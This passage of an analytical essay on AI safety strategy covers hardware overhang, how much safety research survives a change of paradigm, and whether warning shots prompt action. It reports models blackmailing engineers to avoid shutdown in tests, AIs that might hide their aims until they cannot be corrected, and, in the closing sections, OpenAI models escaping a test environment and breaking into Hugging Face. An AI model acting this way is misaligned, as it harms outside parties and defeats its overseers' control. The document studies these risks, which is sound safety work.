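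The trends in the table also apply without a pause. At Genewein and colleagues' rates, effective compute would grow about 1,400-fold in three years, so a pause could at most squeeze that growth into a shorter period. A 32,000-fold gain would take 4.3 years at those rates, so the reader was assuming faster progress during a pause than the world has had without one.

A pause would probably slow progress in chips, training spending and algorithms. If chips improved at Epoch AI's rate, spending on training runs stayed flat and algorithms advanced at half their usual pace on a logarithmic scale, the gain after three years would be about 11-fold, or one normal year of progress. Even an 11-fold jump would be risky if it came all at once, but companies would still need time to assemble the chips and train the model.

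How much chip makers would slow down is the hardest part to judge. The essay's unnamed author thought a recent chip shortage showed that manufacturers were cautious even during a boom, and would be more cautious if their biggest customers stopped buying. The reader replied that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, and that people would keep using existing AI models. Epoch AI's figures partly support the reader. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its share to serve customers. But much recent investment depends on expectations of better models, so a long pause could still reduce it considerably.

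Another reader thought the kind of pause mattered most. If governments stopped only the largest training runs, researchers could continue improving algorithms, and most of the overhang would build up anyway. Some might also look for a paradigm that the rules didn't cover. A pause on the continuous path could then bring a breakthrough sooner, with plenty of hardware ready for it. One commenter preferred to delay new chip factories, because lost time is much harder to make up in opening a factory than in software.

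### Racing to use up the hardware

Altman's 2023 case for building AGI early was partly that it would avoid a hardware overhang. The argument is that if the most advanced AI always needs a large share of the world's hardware, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of fast copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

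They think intelligence probably has thresholds, beyond which gradual improvement has much larger effects. Humans evolved gradually from ape-like ancestors, but other animals still had no time to adapt. An AI that used much of the world's hardware might similarly be able to design better algorithms and chips, and soon there could be a thousand AIs smarter than people. They see a lot of room for such improvement, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, whereas a person uses about 100 watts. They also point out that a company could run many copies of an AI on the hardware it had used to train it.

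Yudkowsky and Soares also object that building more powerful AI quickly does not teach people how to align it. Developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and they think nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want. In their view, a gradual series of stronger models mostly brings danger closer. OpenAI disagrees, since its safety plan depends on learning from each model before building the next.

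Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse Altman of using overhang as an excuse, because he later rushed to build far more hardware. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This undermines the original argument as a description of what OpenAI is doing, but doesn't refute the argument itself. Racing can keep an overhang small only if the racers don't also speed up chip production. If LLMs turn out not to be enough for AGI, the data centres built for them will be available to whatever replaces LLMs.

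### How much notice could an overhang remove?

On the breakthrough path, an overhang could save developers years of building. Suppose a team gets a new method working on 100 chips, and it becomes dangerous when trained on a million. A company that started with 100 chips and quadrupled its compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, would take 6.6 years to reach that scale. A company that already had a million chips could train at that scale as soon as it had adapted its software and checked that the method worked at larger scales, perhaps within months.

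In the earlier worked example, people recognise the new paradigm after 11 years, and it becomes dangerous one year later. If developers had to spend two more years building data centres, notice would be three years instead of one, and usable lead time would be 5.2 years instead of 3.2. An overhang that removed those two years would shorten usable lead time by the full two years, because the right kind of AI would already have appeared when they began.

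Safety researchers could estimate how large a jump is possible by comparing the hardware used for a new method's first good results with the largest data centre available. That gap keeps growing for methods that start on little hardware, because record capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing capacity sold worldwide is doubling every nine months.

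No comparable jump is possible on the continuous path, because the leading companies already train LLMs on an enormous scale. Even if OpenAI had taken over every AI chip running at the end of 2025, its compute would have grown only about ninefold, slightly less than effective compute grows in a year. In the worked example, a jump of that size would cut the continuous path's usable lead time from 3.6 years to about 2.7.

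The larger effect would come after the first AGI, when its developer could use the training hardware to run a million copies of it as AI researchers. But the copies would also need chips to test their ideas, and running more copies would leave fewer chips for those experiments.

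## How much of today's safety research would survive a change of paradigm?

The worked example assumes that a fifth of earlier safety work carries over to a new paradigm. Each additional tenth that carried over would add 1.1 years to the usable lead time on the breakthrough path. The record of past safety research somewhat narrows the plausible range for the share that carries over.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

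In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when people should work on threats to humanity's survival. He argues that people are "nearsighted" about time, meaning they see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that it was the wrong kind or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He had a long wait in mind, since the median expert in a survey he cites expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

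Other work benefits from an early start. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner, and people who train early have longer to use their skills. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work. Money and political influence also keep their value, because people can apply them to whatever problem turns out to matter.

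Ord's last reason for starting early is that some work has to happen in stages, just as builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before its ninth. He was least sure about this reason. The business examples he knew suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks alignment needs far longer. In *a note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

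Soares expects theory to be the slow part of alignment research. He thinks researchers may have to replace their basic concepts several times, and each replacement may need a new generation that grew up with the old ones. He thinks observing how AI systems behave is much easier to divide among many people. One reader objected that engineering speeds up enormously in wartime, when governments assign more people to it. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large teams will be useful once somebody has worked out how to align AI in principle.

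The numbers in Soares's example are made up, but even a much shorter chain of research would change how much a quiet year is worth. If a theory takes six years to develop, one year of notice is not enough, no matter how many people join. The usable-time formula doesn't reflect this, because in it an earlier year is never worth more than a year of notice. For slow theoretical work, the quiet years may be the only ones that help, provided the theory is general enough to apply to an AI that doesn't exist yet.

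### What each method depends on

A safety method survives a change of paradigm if the new AI still has whatever the method needs:

| Work | What it needs | Likely carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an AI's written reasoning | AI that does its thinking in human language | Low |
| Interpreting a transformer's internals | The transformer's particular structure | Low |
| Training on a written constitution | AI that picks up knowledge and character from documents | Low |
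| Evaluations | Tasks that any AI can attempt, and abilities that don't change after the test | Partial |
| Training from feedback | AI that learns from scores, and judges who can score its work | Partial |
| Threat models (accounts of how AI could cause harm) | An idea of the AI's possible aims and abilities, but not of its design | High |
| Incident reporting | A record of what happened | High |
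| Security | Control over what the AI can reach | High |
| Institutions | Trained staff and legal powers | High |

Developers may lose the ability to read an AI's reasoning even if the paradigm stays the same. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers therefore increasingly need to inspect what happens inside the network. They could probably record the internal activity of a different kind of network too, but they would have to work out again what that activity means.

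Interpretability researchers, who study those internals, have also turned to shorter-term problems. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. It now favours research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made in 2025. This makes sense if LLMs lead to AGI soon. But it probably means that less of the work would carry over to a new paradigm, because a general theory of how networks learn would have been more likely to outlast the transformer than a monitor for one family of models.

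An AI constitution describes how a developer wants its AI to behave and why. Training on documents about the constitution suits LLMs because they learn most of what they know from documents. An AI that learned mainly from video or its own actions might have no stage of training where such documents would help.

Evaluations and feedback training can both be used on AIs that aren't LLMs. AISI could test a new kind of AI on its simulated company networks as easily as it tests Claude, though a failed attack would be less reassuring if the AI could keep learning after the test. Feedback training works on any AI that learns from a score, but people must be able to judge what they are scoring. DeepMind suggests helping them by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. That might still work under a new paradigm. But an LLM already knows a great deal about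 human concepts when feedback training begins, and an AI that learned from scratch might interpret the judge's scores differently.

Security measures carry over well because they don't depend on how an AI thinks. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes treating AI like a possibly disloyal employee, by limiting its access, logging what it does and looking for unusual behaviour. The paper's plan against misuse, however, assumes that dangerous abilities will appear first in leading models from a few central developers. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card could be enough for the new AI, that AI might exist outside any well-guarded company.

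### What survived the arrival of LLMs

The rise of LLMs is a partial test of whether safety research survives a change of paradigm, because much of the earlier research was about a different kind of AI, an agent pursuing a goal that its programmers had written for it.

Older ideas about what could go wrong have stayed relevant. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. Developers now test LLMs for this behavior. In one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios, a model is given information that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies have used the affair to blackmail the engineer.

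In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained game-playing programs and simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. A second network learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Developers later used the same method on LLMs, and it became central to the industry.

The mathematical research has been used less so far. MIRI worked for years on agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and deal with uncertainty about its own conclusions. Companies use little or none of it in training LLMs, and DeepMind lists it among the longer-term bets outside its main plan. But Byrnes expects the next paradigm to fit the older picture of AI better than LLMs do, so research that LLMs made look irrelevant might apply again.

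This test probably overestimates how much research carries over, because people remember the ideas that lasted and forget many that didn't. Training from feedback also began after deep learning had become dominant. Its success shows that a method can move from game-playing networks to language models, a smaller change than the one Byrnes expects.

### How far safety training carries over among LLMs

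Safety training can fail to carry over to a new setting even when the paradigm stays the same. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats. The models behaved well in chats, but as agents with access to tools they sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to the difference between the two settings.

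Researchers first tried the obvious fix of training a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation similar to those in their tests. The rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on examples so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

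Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This worked about as well with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in an audit. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

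These results suggest that teaching an AI the reasons for good behaviour generalises further than showing it examples. That lesson might outlast LLMs even if the documents became useless. But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models grow.

Other developers have had mixed results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, extra training on documents about well-behaved AI affected a model's behaviour in situations close to the documents, but made no detectable difference when the model worked as an agent. By contrast, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models on documents about their intended values substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents. The two groups used different documents, models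 and tests, any of which could explain the difference. Developers still can't assume that a method that works on one company's LLM will work on another's.

OpenAI had more success when it used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits. The model's behaviour improved even in seemingly unrelated situations, and became harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or further training. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied found fixes that worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had trained. These results are encouraging for the continuous path, where each generation is a larger or better-trained version of the last. They are weaker evidence about a new paradigm, because the larger models learned in the same basic way.

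The most recent overall judgement is less hopeful. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he was still very worried about future LLMs, though he thought most current ones were "pretty well aligned". If training in chats can fail to prepare an LLM for work as an agent, developers are unlikely to learn much from it about how to train an AI that learns by a different method.

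### Waiting for the right AI to study

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that extra time became valuable only when models became good enough to study. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, so using them to study alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and he supports pacing AI development partly because he thinks another year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

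Amodei's view implies a carry-over close to zero for 2023 alignment research in the usable-time formula. That seems too low, since developers were already training models from human feedback by then and still do. Biologists learned much of what they know about genes from bacteria and the viruses that infect them, and most of it turned out to hold for people. Researchers can likewise learn about advanced AI from a very different system, as long as they study something the two have in common.

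Amodei's argument fits the continuous path well, because on that path today's models are early versions of the dangerous ones. If AGI needs a breakthrough, it may be so different from LLMs that an extra two years of studying them would teach researchers much less than he hopes. Governments could still use the time.

DeepMind openly makes the same bet. It wants an "anytime" plan, made of methods it could put into practice whenever dangerous AI arrives, and it considers the current paradigm the most plausible route to such AI. Other approaches have less money and expertise behind them, and in 2025 DeepMind saw little evidence that any of them was close to maturity. DeepMind looked in detail only as far as 2030. If progress stalls, it expects the plan to fail fairly gracefully, because the danger would also grow more slowly. If a new paradigm takes over, it says many of its plans "will no longer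 be appropriate".

DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm is broader than LLMs. It covers methods that use large amounts of compute and data for learning and search, including the ones behind AlphaGo. Some of the systems that LeCun and Sutton want could fit this definition, in which case more of DeepMind's plan might survive. But DeepMind also postpones work on the risk that an AI will learn so much while it works that its goals change, which could undo its safety training. It does so because current models seem too weak at this kind of learning, but several critics of LLMs want to build AI that is strong at it.

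DeepMind thinks it can safely defer such risks because AI ability rarely jumps, so researchers should see each danger coming and have time to respond. Byrnes expects at most two years' notice, which would be too late to start preparing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says researchers need to work out technical alignment and ways to test an AI in isolation while the new paradigm is still obscure and has produced only toy demonstrations, or even earlier. He also expects the new AI to be much more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs are, so methods that work on LLMs may have solved only an easier problem.

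An AI that nobody has invented is hard to study, but Byrnes thinks researchers can already start. He expects the next paradigm to resemble the human brain, so he studies brains. A researcher could, for example, ask how people come to care about others, and whether an AI that learned in a similar way could come to care about people too.

The obvious objection is the problem Ord calls nearsightedness. If the next paradigm isn't like the brain, much of this work will have prepared for the wrong kind of system. Researchers could reduce that risk by studying features that also appear in other proposals, such as predicting the results of actions and continuing to learn from them. Existing game-playing and robotic agents do both in simple forms. A safety researcher could train one to behave well, let it keep learning for months, and see whether the good behaviour lasts.

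Another objection is that working out how the brain learns may help someone else build the dangerous AI. Byrnes desperately hopes that people trying to reproduce the cortex's algorithm will keep failing until there is a better safety plan. The research most likely to survive a change of paradigm may therefore also be the most dangerous to publish. Soares accepts a similar risk for theoretical alignment work, as long as researchers don't publish advances that would bring AGI much closer.

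### A range for carry-over

A rough estimate needs two sets of numbers: how preparation divides among the three kinds of work, and how much of each kind survives. All of the figures below are judgements, including the shares:

| Kind of work | Share of preparation | Low carry-over | High carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to LLMs | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Partly general | 30% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| General | 20% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
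| **Weighted total** | 100% | **0.16** | **0.46** |

LLM-specific work could become worthless if the new AI learned nothing from text, but it would keep some value if developers combined the new method with an LLM, as Greenblatt expects. The low figure for the partly general work reflects the possibility that tests will miss what an AI learns later, and that judges won't be able to follow its answers. The general work should mostly last, but its low figure reflects Byrnes's scenario, in which a small group with ordinary hardware escapes most of the security and institutions built around large companies.

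The first two rows of the table, which cover technical research alone, give a range of about 0.08 to 0.35. Ord's "less than a tenth" is near the bottom of this range, although his figure also accounts for work that others would have done anyway or could have done more easily later.

The breakthrough path has 1 + 0.16 × 11 = 2.8 usable years if the carry-over is 0.16, and 6.1 if it is 0.46. The continuous path has 3.6, so the breakthrough path could have less usable time or considerably more.

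People can also raise carry-over by choosing different work. Suppose they cut LLM-specific work from 50% to 30% of the total and doubled general work to 40%. The range would rise to between 0.26 and 0.60, and even the low end would give the breakthrough path 3.9 usable years. But people would be less prepared for the continuous path, because they would spend less of its three years of notice on LLM-specific work, which is the most useful kind on that path.

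## Does gradual progress give warnings that people act on?

The usable-time formula counts every year of notice in full, but a government may not act on what researchers show it in that time. Many people expect this problem to be solved by a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act in time. A warning shot can only help if smaller failures come before the catastrophic one and people respond to them. Gradual progress makes early failures more likely, but it may also make people less likely to respond.

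### Do smaller failures come first?

Rohin Shah gives the usual argument for expecting early failures. If AI improves gradually, some AIs will try to deceive people and fail before any can do it well enough to take power. People will catch these attempts, and developers can then work on the problem while little is at stake. One forum commenter expects obvious failures, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening users and AI soldiers deserting.

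The main objection is that a capable AI might wait to misbehave. If it had aims its developers didn't want, and understood that they could retrain it or switch it off, it would have a reason to behave well until they couldn't. Shah's argument covers this case, since an AI must become good at hiding its aims, and its clumsy attempts should come first. But the outcome then depends on how developers respond. If they train a model until their tests no longer catch it misbehaving, they may have removed the unwanted aim or only taught the model to hide it, and the test results would be the same either way.

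In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any earlier disaster would come from a much weaker AI, so people could easily learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that faulty AI could almost guarantee a warning. An AI with bad aims may also have bad judgement, including about its own chances of success. The AI that most overestimates its chances would tend to act first and fail.

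This is more reassuring if there are many different AIs. Suppose each has a 5% chance of acting far too early. With 50 independently built AIs, the chance that at least one does so is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If all 50 are copies of one model, they share the same judgement, so the chance stays close to 5%. Similar AIs might also all misbehave in a situation that none of them had met in training, without a small failure beforehand. The real world is between these cases, since several companies build leading models but use similar methods.

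The evidence so far fits Shah's view. Developers have caught LLMs blackmailing fictional engineers in tests, well before any LLM could take over a country. But this evidence is incomplete, because researchers can only count the failures they noticed.

### Why people might not respond

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks no event will give people such a shared signal about AGI. He expects people to keep waiting for others to show that it's acceptable to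 worry, and experts to keep disagreeing until very late.

People can also disagree about whether an event is a warning at all, because what one person considers a warning may look to another like a small bug that engineers can easily fix. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People also have very different thresholds for what counts. Someone at MIRI counted only events about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly. They put the chance of ever seeing one at 12%, but called that number unstable.

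Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, is a common example of a warning that people acted on. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* doubts that a similar event would prompt as much action now, because political groups get their news from different feeds and no longer share a view of the world. If so, even a clear signal might not create the shared knowledge that makes a fire alarm useful.

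People can also get used to a danger that grows in small steps. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of the year. Although films have taught people for decades to fear armed robots, the press has mostly covered these developments as defence-industry news.

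### COVID-19 as a practice run

In 2022 Nate Soares used the pandemic to test whether governments learn from warning shots. Early in 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice. One target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or dangerous to study it. Few researchers want to do this work, governments often pay for it, and no large industry depends on it. Soares thought the campaigners had achieved almost nothing, even though COVID-19 had just killed tens of millions of people. He concluded that a warning shot was very unlikely to lead to coordination on AI, a much harder task, where companies have enormous sums at stake.

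Several readers thought he relied too heavily on one example. One listed problems that governments had handled well, including the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Governments acted on some of these without a disaster. A reader in Britain had found pandemic policy easy to influence and wished more people had tried. Another thought a warning shot might persuade the leading companies to slow down even if no law changed, which could give safety researchers a couple of years.

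A defender of Soares replied that AGI is a harder problem than any on the list, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. Soares asked why sensible advisers would be much more influential in 2041 than in 2021. One answer was that the advisers would be older and more senior. Campaigners in other fields expect a major reform to take six to ten years and to fail several times before it passes.

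Later events partly support both sides. The United States did eventually act in May 2025, when President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place. But that was five years after the pandemic began, longer than the notice on either path in the earlier worked example.

### Eight conditions for a warning that works

Researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI published a framework in 2026 for predicting whether a warning shot would succeed. By success they mean that it leads to effective action against superintelligence. They list eight conditions and consider several kinds of event, including an AI-driven cyberattack on services such as power, fuel and water:

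| Condition | What it requires | AI-driven attack on vital services |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Plausible, though defenders may get powerful AI first |
| Timely | People can still prevent the worst | Probably, since hackers already use AI agents |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to be a shared moment | Doubtful, because attacks may get worse bit by bit |
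| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Doubtful, because experts have predicted it for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it | Probably, since AI agents can leave clear signs |
| Causing backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, because they may want more AI for defence |
| Response ready | A workable policy exists, and people are pushing for it | Depends on the advocates more than on the attack |

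Two older attacks show that more sophisticated attacks don't always make a stronger impression. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals demanded a ransom from Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol to the southeastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but the American one caused petrol queues and panic buying, and people outside the security profession remember it better.

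Backlash against AI is hard to produce because the same abilities help both attackers and defenders. After a serious attack, governments might pay for more powerful AI to protect their networks. If a hostile country attacked during a crisis, most of the anger would fall on that country. The framework concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so people who want action should not wait for one.

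If each of the eight conditions had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, a single event would meet all eight only 17% of the time. With five separate events, the chance that at least one meets all eight would be about 60%. The continuous path allows more small failures, so it is more likely to produce one that meets every condition, unless each failure makes people less sensitive to the next.

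Some useful responses also don't require all of these conditions. A government can make companies report accidents even if the public hasn't turned against AI. In 1974, scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments without a sudden or visceral event to prompt them, although they had no large industry to persuade.

### How the two paths affect a warning

On the continuous path, companies release many models to huge numbers of people before any model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. This makes a warning shot more likely, and more likely to come in time. People already know what LLMs are, so they can see that AI was responsible, and any rule they adopt will apply to the kind of AI that matters. However, each failure will probably be only a little worse than the last, and so less sudden and surprising. Backlash also gets harder every year as more businesses depend on AI.

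If AGI needs a breakthrough, the new kind of AI may have few chances to fail in public. Byrnes expects almost nobody to use it before it becomes superintelligent, and a small company could keep a laboratory accident quiet. If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions will do valuable work first, something could go visibly wrong over a period of perhaps six months to a few years. Such a failure would be more surprising than another LLM incident, and fewer businesses would want to protect the technology. But officials might treat it as an LLM problem, or find they had no policy for any other kind of AI.

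If advanced AI requires a breakthrough, problems with LLMs can also serve as useful warnings during the long wait for a new idea. For example, a government could create an inspection agency after an LLM accident, and that agency could later inspect a different kind of AI. The warning would be less useful if it only led engineers to patch a flaw specific to LLMs.

The timing of a warning matters as much as its strength. In the worked example, if officials start work only after a warning shot halfway through the notice period, they have 18 months left on the continuous path and six months on the breakthrough path. An agency that needs 18 months to make a rule would have just enough time on the continuous path.

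### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told them to attack it.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several similar incidents from the previous nine months that drew much less attention. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February, somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview had got out of a test environment.

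People may have noticed this time partly because OpenAI stressed how serious the incident was. On 21 July, the company prominently announced that its models were responsible. A company therefore has a lot of influence over whether an accident becomes a warning. But this incident also had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July. If the models had broken into only OpenAI's own network, the public might have learned much less.

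People still disagreed about what the incident meant. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told the news outlet Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was obviously publicity first and an apology second (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the incident as proof that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI also argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Both arguments favor giving more people powerful AI, which is the opposite of the backlash that the framework calls for.

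By the framework's other conditions, the incident was timely, clearly caused by AI and, for most of the public, sudden. It was unexpected only to people who hadn't been paying attention, since the signs had been accumulating for months. Its visceral impact was the weakest of these, because nobody died and no hospital or power station stopped working.

### What happened from July to December

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited the incident. The following week, Sam Altman was in Washington to press for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity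 warning shot* (2026).

Also in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In 2022, a prediction market had put the chance at 7% that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Many mainstream researchers evidently do take it more seriously now, although the statement gives the approach of automated AI research as its reason and doesn't mention Hugging Face.

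On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. By then Anthropic had searched its own data and found three similar but less serious incidents. Meta disclosed another on 6 August.

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require closer monitoring of its more capable models. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen early signs of the behaviour in late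 May, about eight weeks before the company uncovered the break-in, but the warning had not reached the people who needed it.

Political activity was greatest in September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a narrower safety bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that this bill might appear within a week, but by 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee work on a bill would have to wait until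 after the November election.

President Trump's statements changed several times. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he and the leaders of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which he called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord left open the possibility that its steps would later become law. The day after the signing, Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Altman declined an invitation to testify (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

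On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He had moved from dismissing the danger to accepting that it needed managing, but he had not accepted strong rules.

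Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC began the inquiry in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies.

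In an October AP-NORC survey, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). These polls don't measure how much the incident changed people's minds, which would require answers to the same questions from before July.

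### What the incident changed

Several of these events would probably have happened without the Hugging Face incident. The table separates them by how directly they followed from it:

| Response | Link to the incident | Legal force by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause and monitoring | Direct, though its next model was also a reason | None, as these are company policies |
| House "kill switch" bill | Direct | None, as it had not become law |
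| Letters, questions and Senate hearing | Direct | No new rule |
| Voluntary White House accord | Partial | None |
| FTC inquiry | Possible | Subpoenas under existing powers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unclear | None, as it had not become law |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Probably secondary | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None in its text | None |

People could easily overestimate the incident's effect, for example on the Senate talks. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that the main motive for the bill was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared AI was getting out of control. The White House accord probably had several causes. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it included protections against AI gaining unintended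 access to other systems, which fits the incident closely. But Trump also wanted to calm public fears about AI, and he used the occasion to back the rapid construction of data centres that many communities oppose.

On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the incident under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its AI agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

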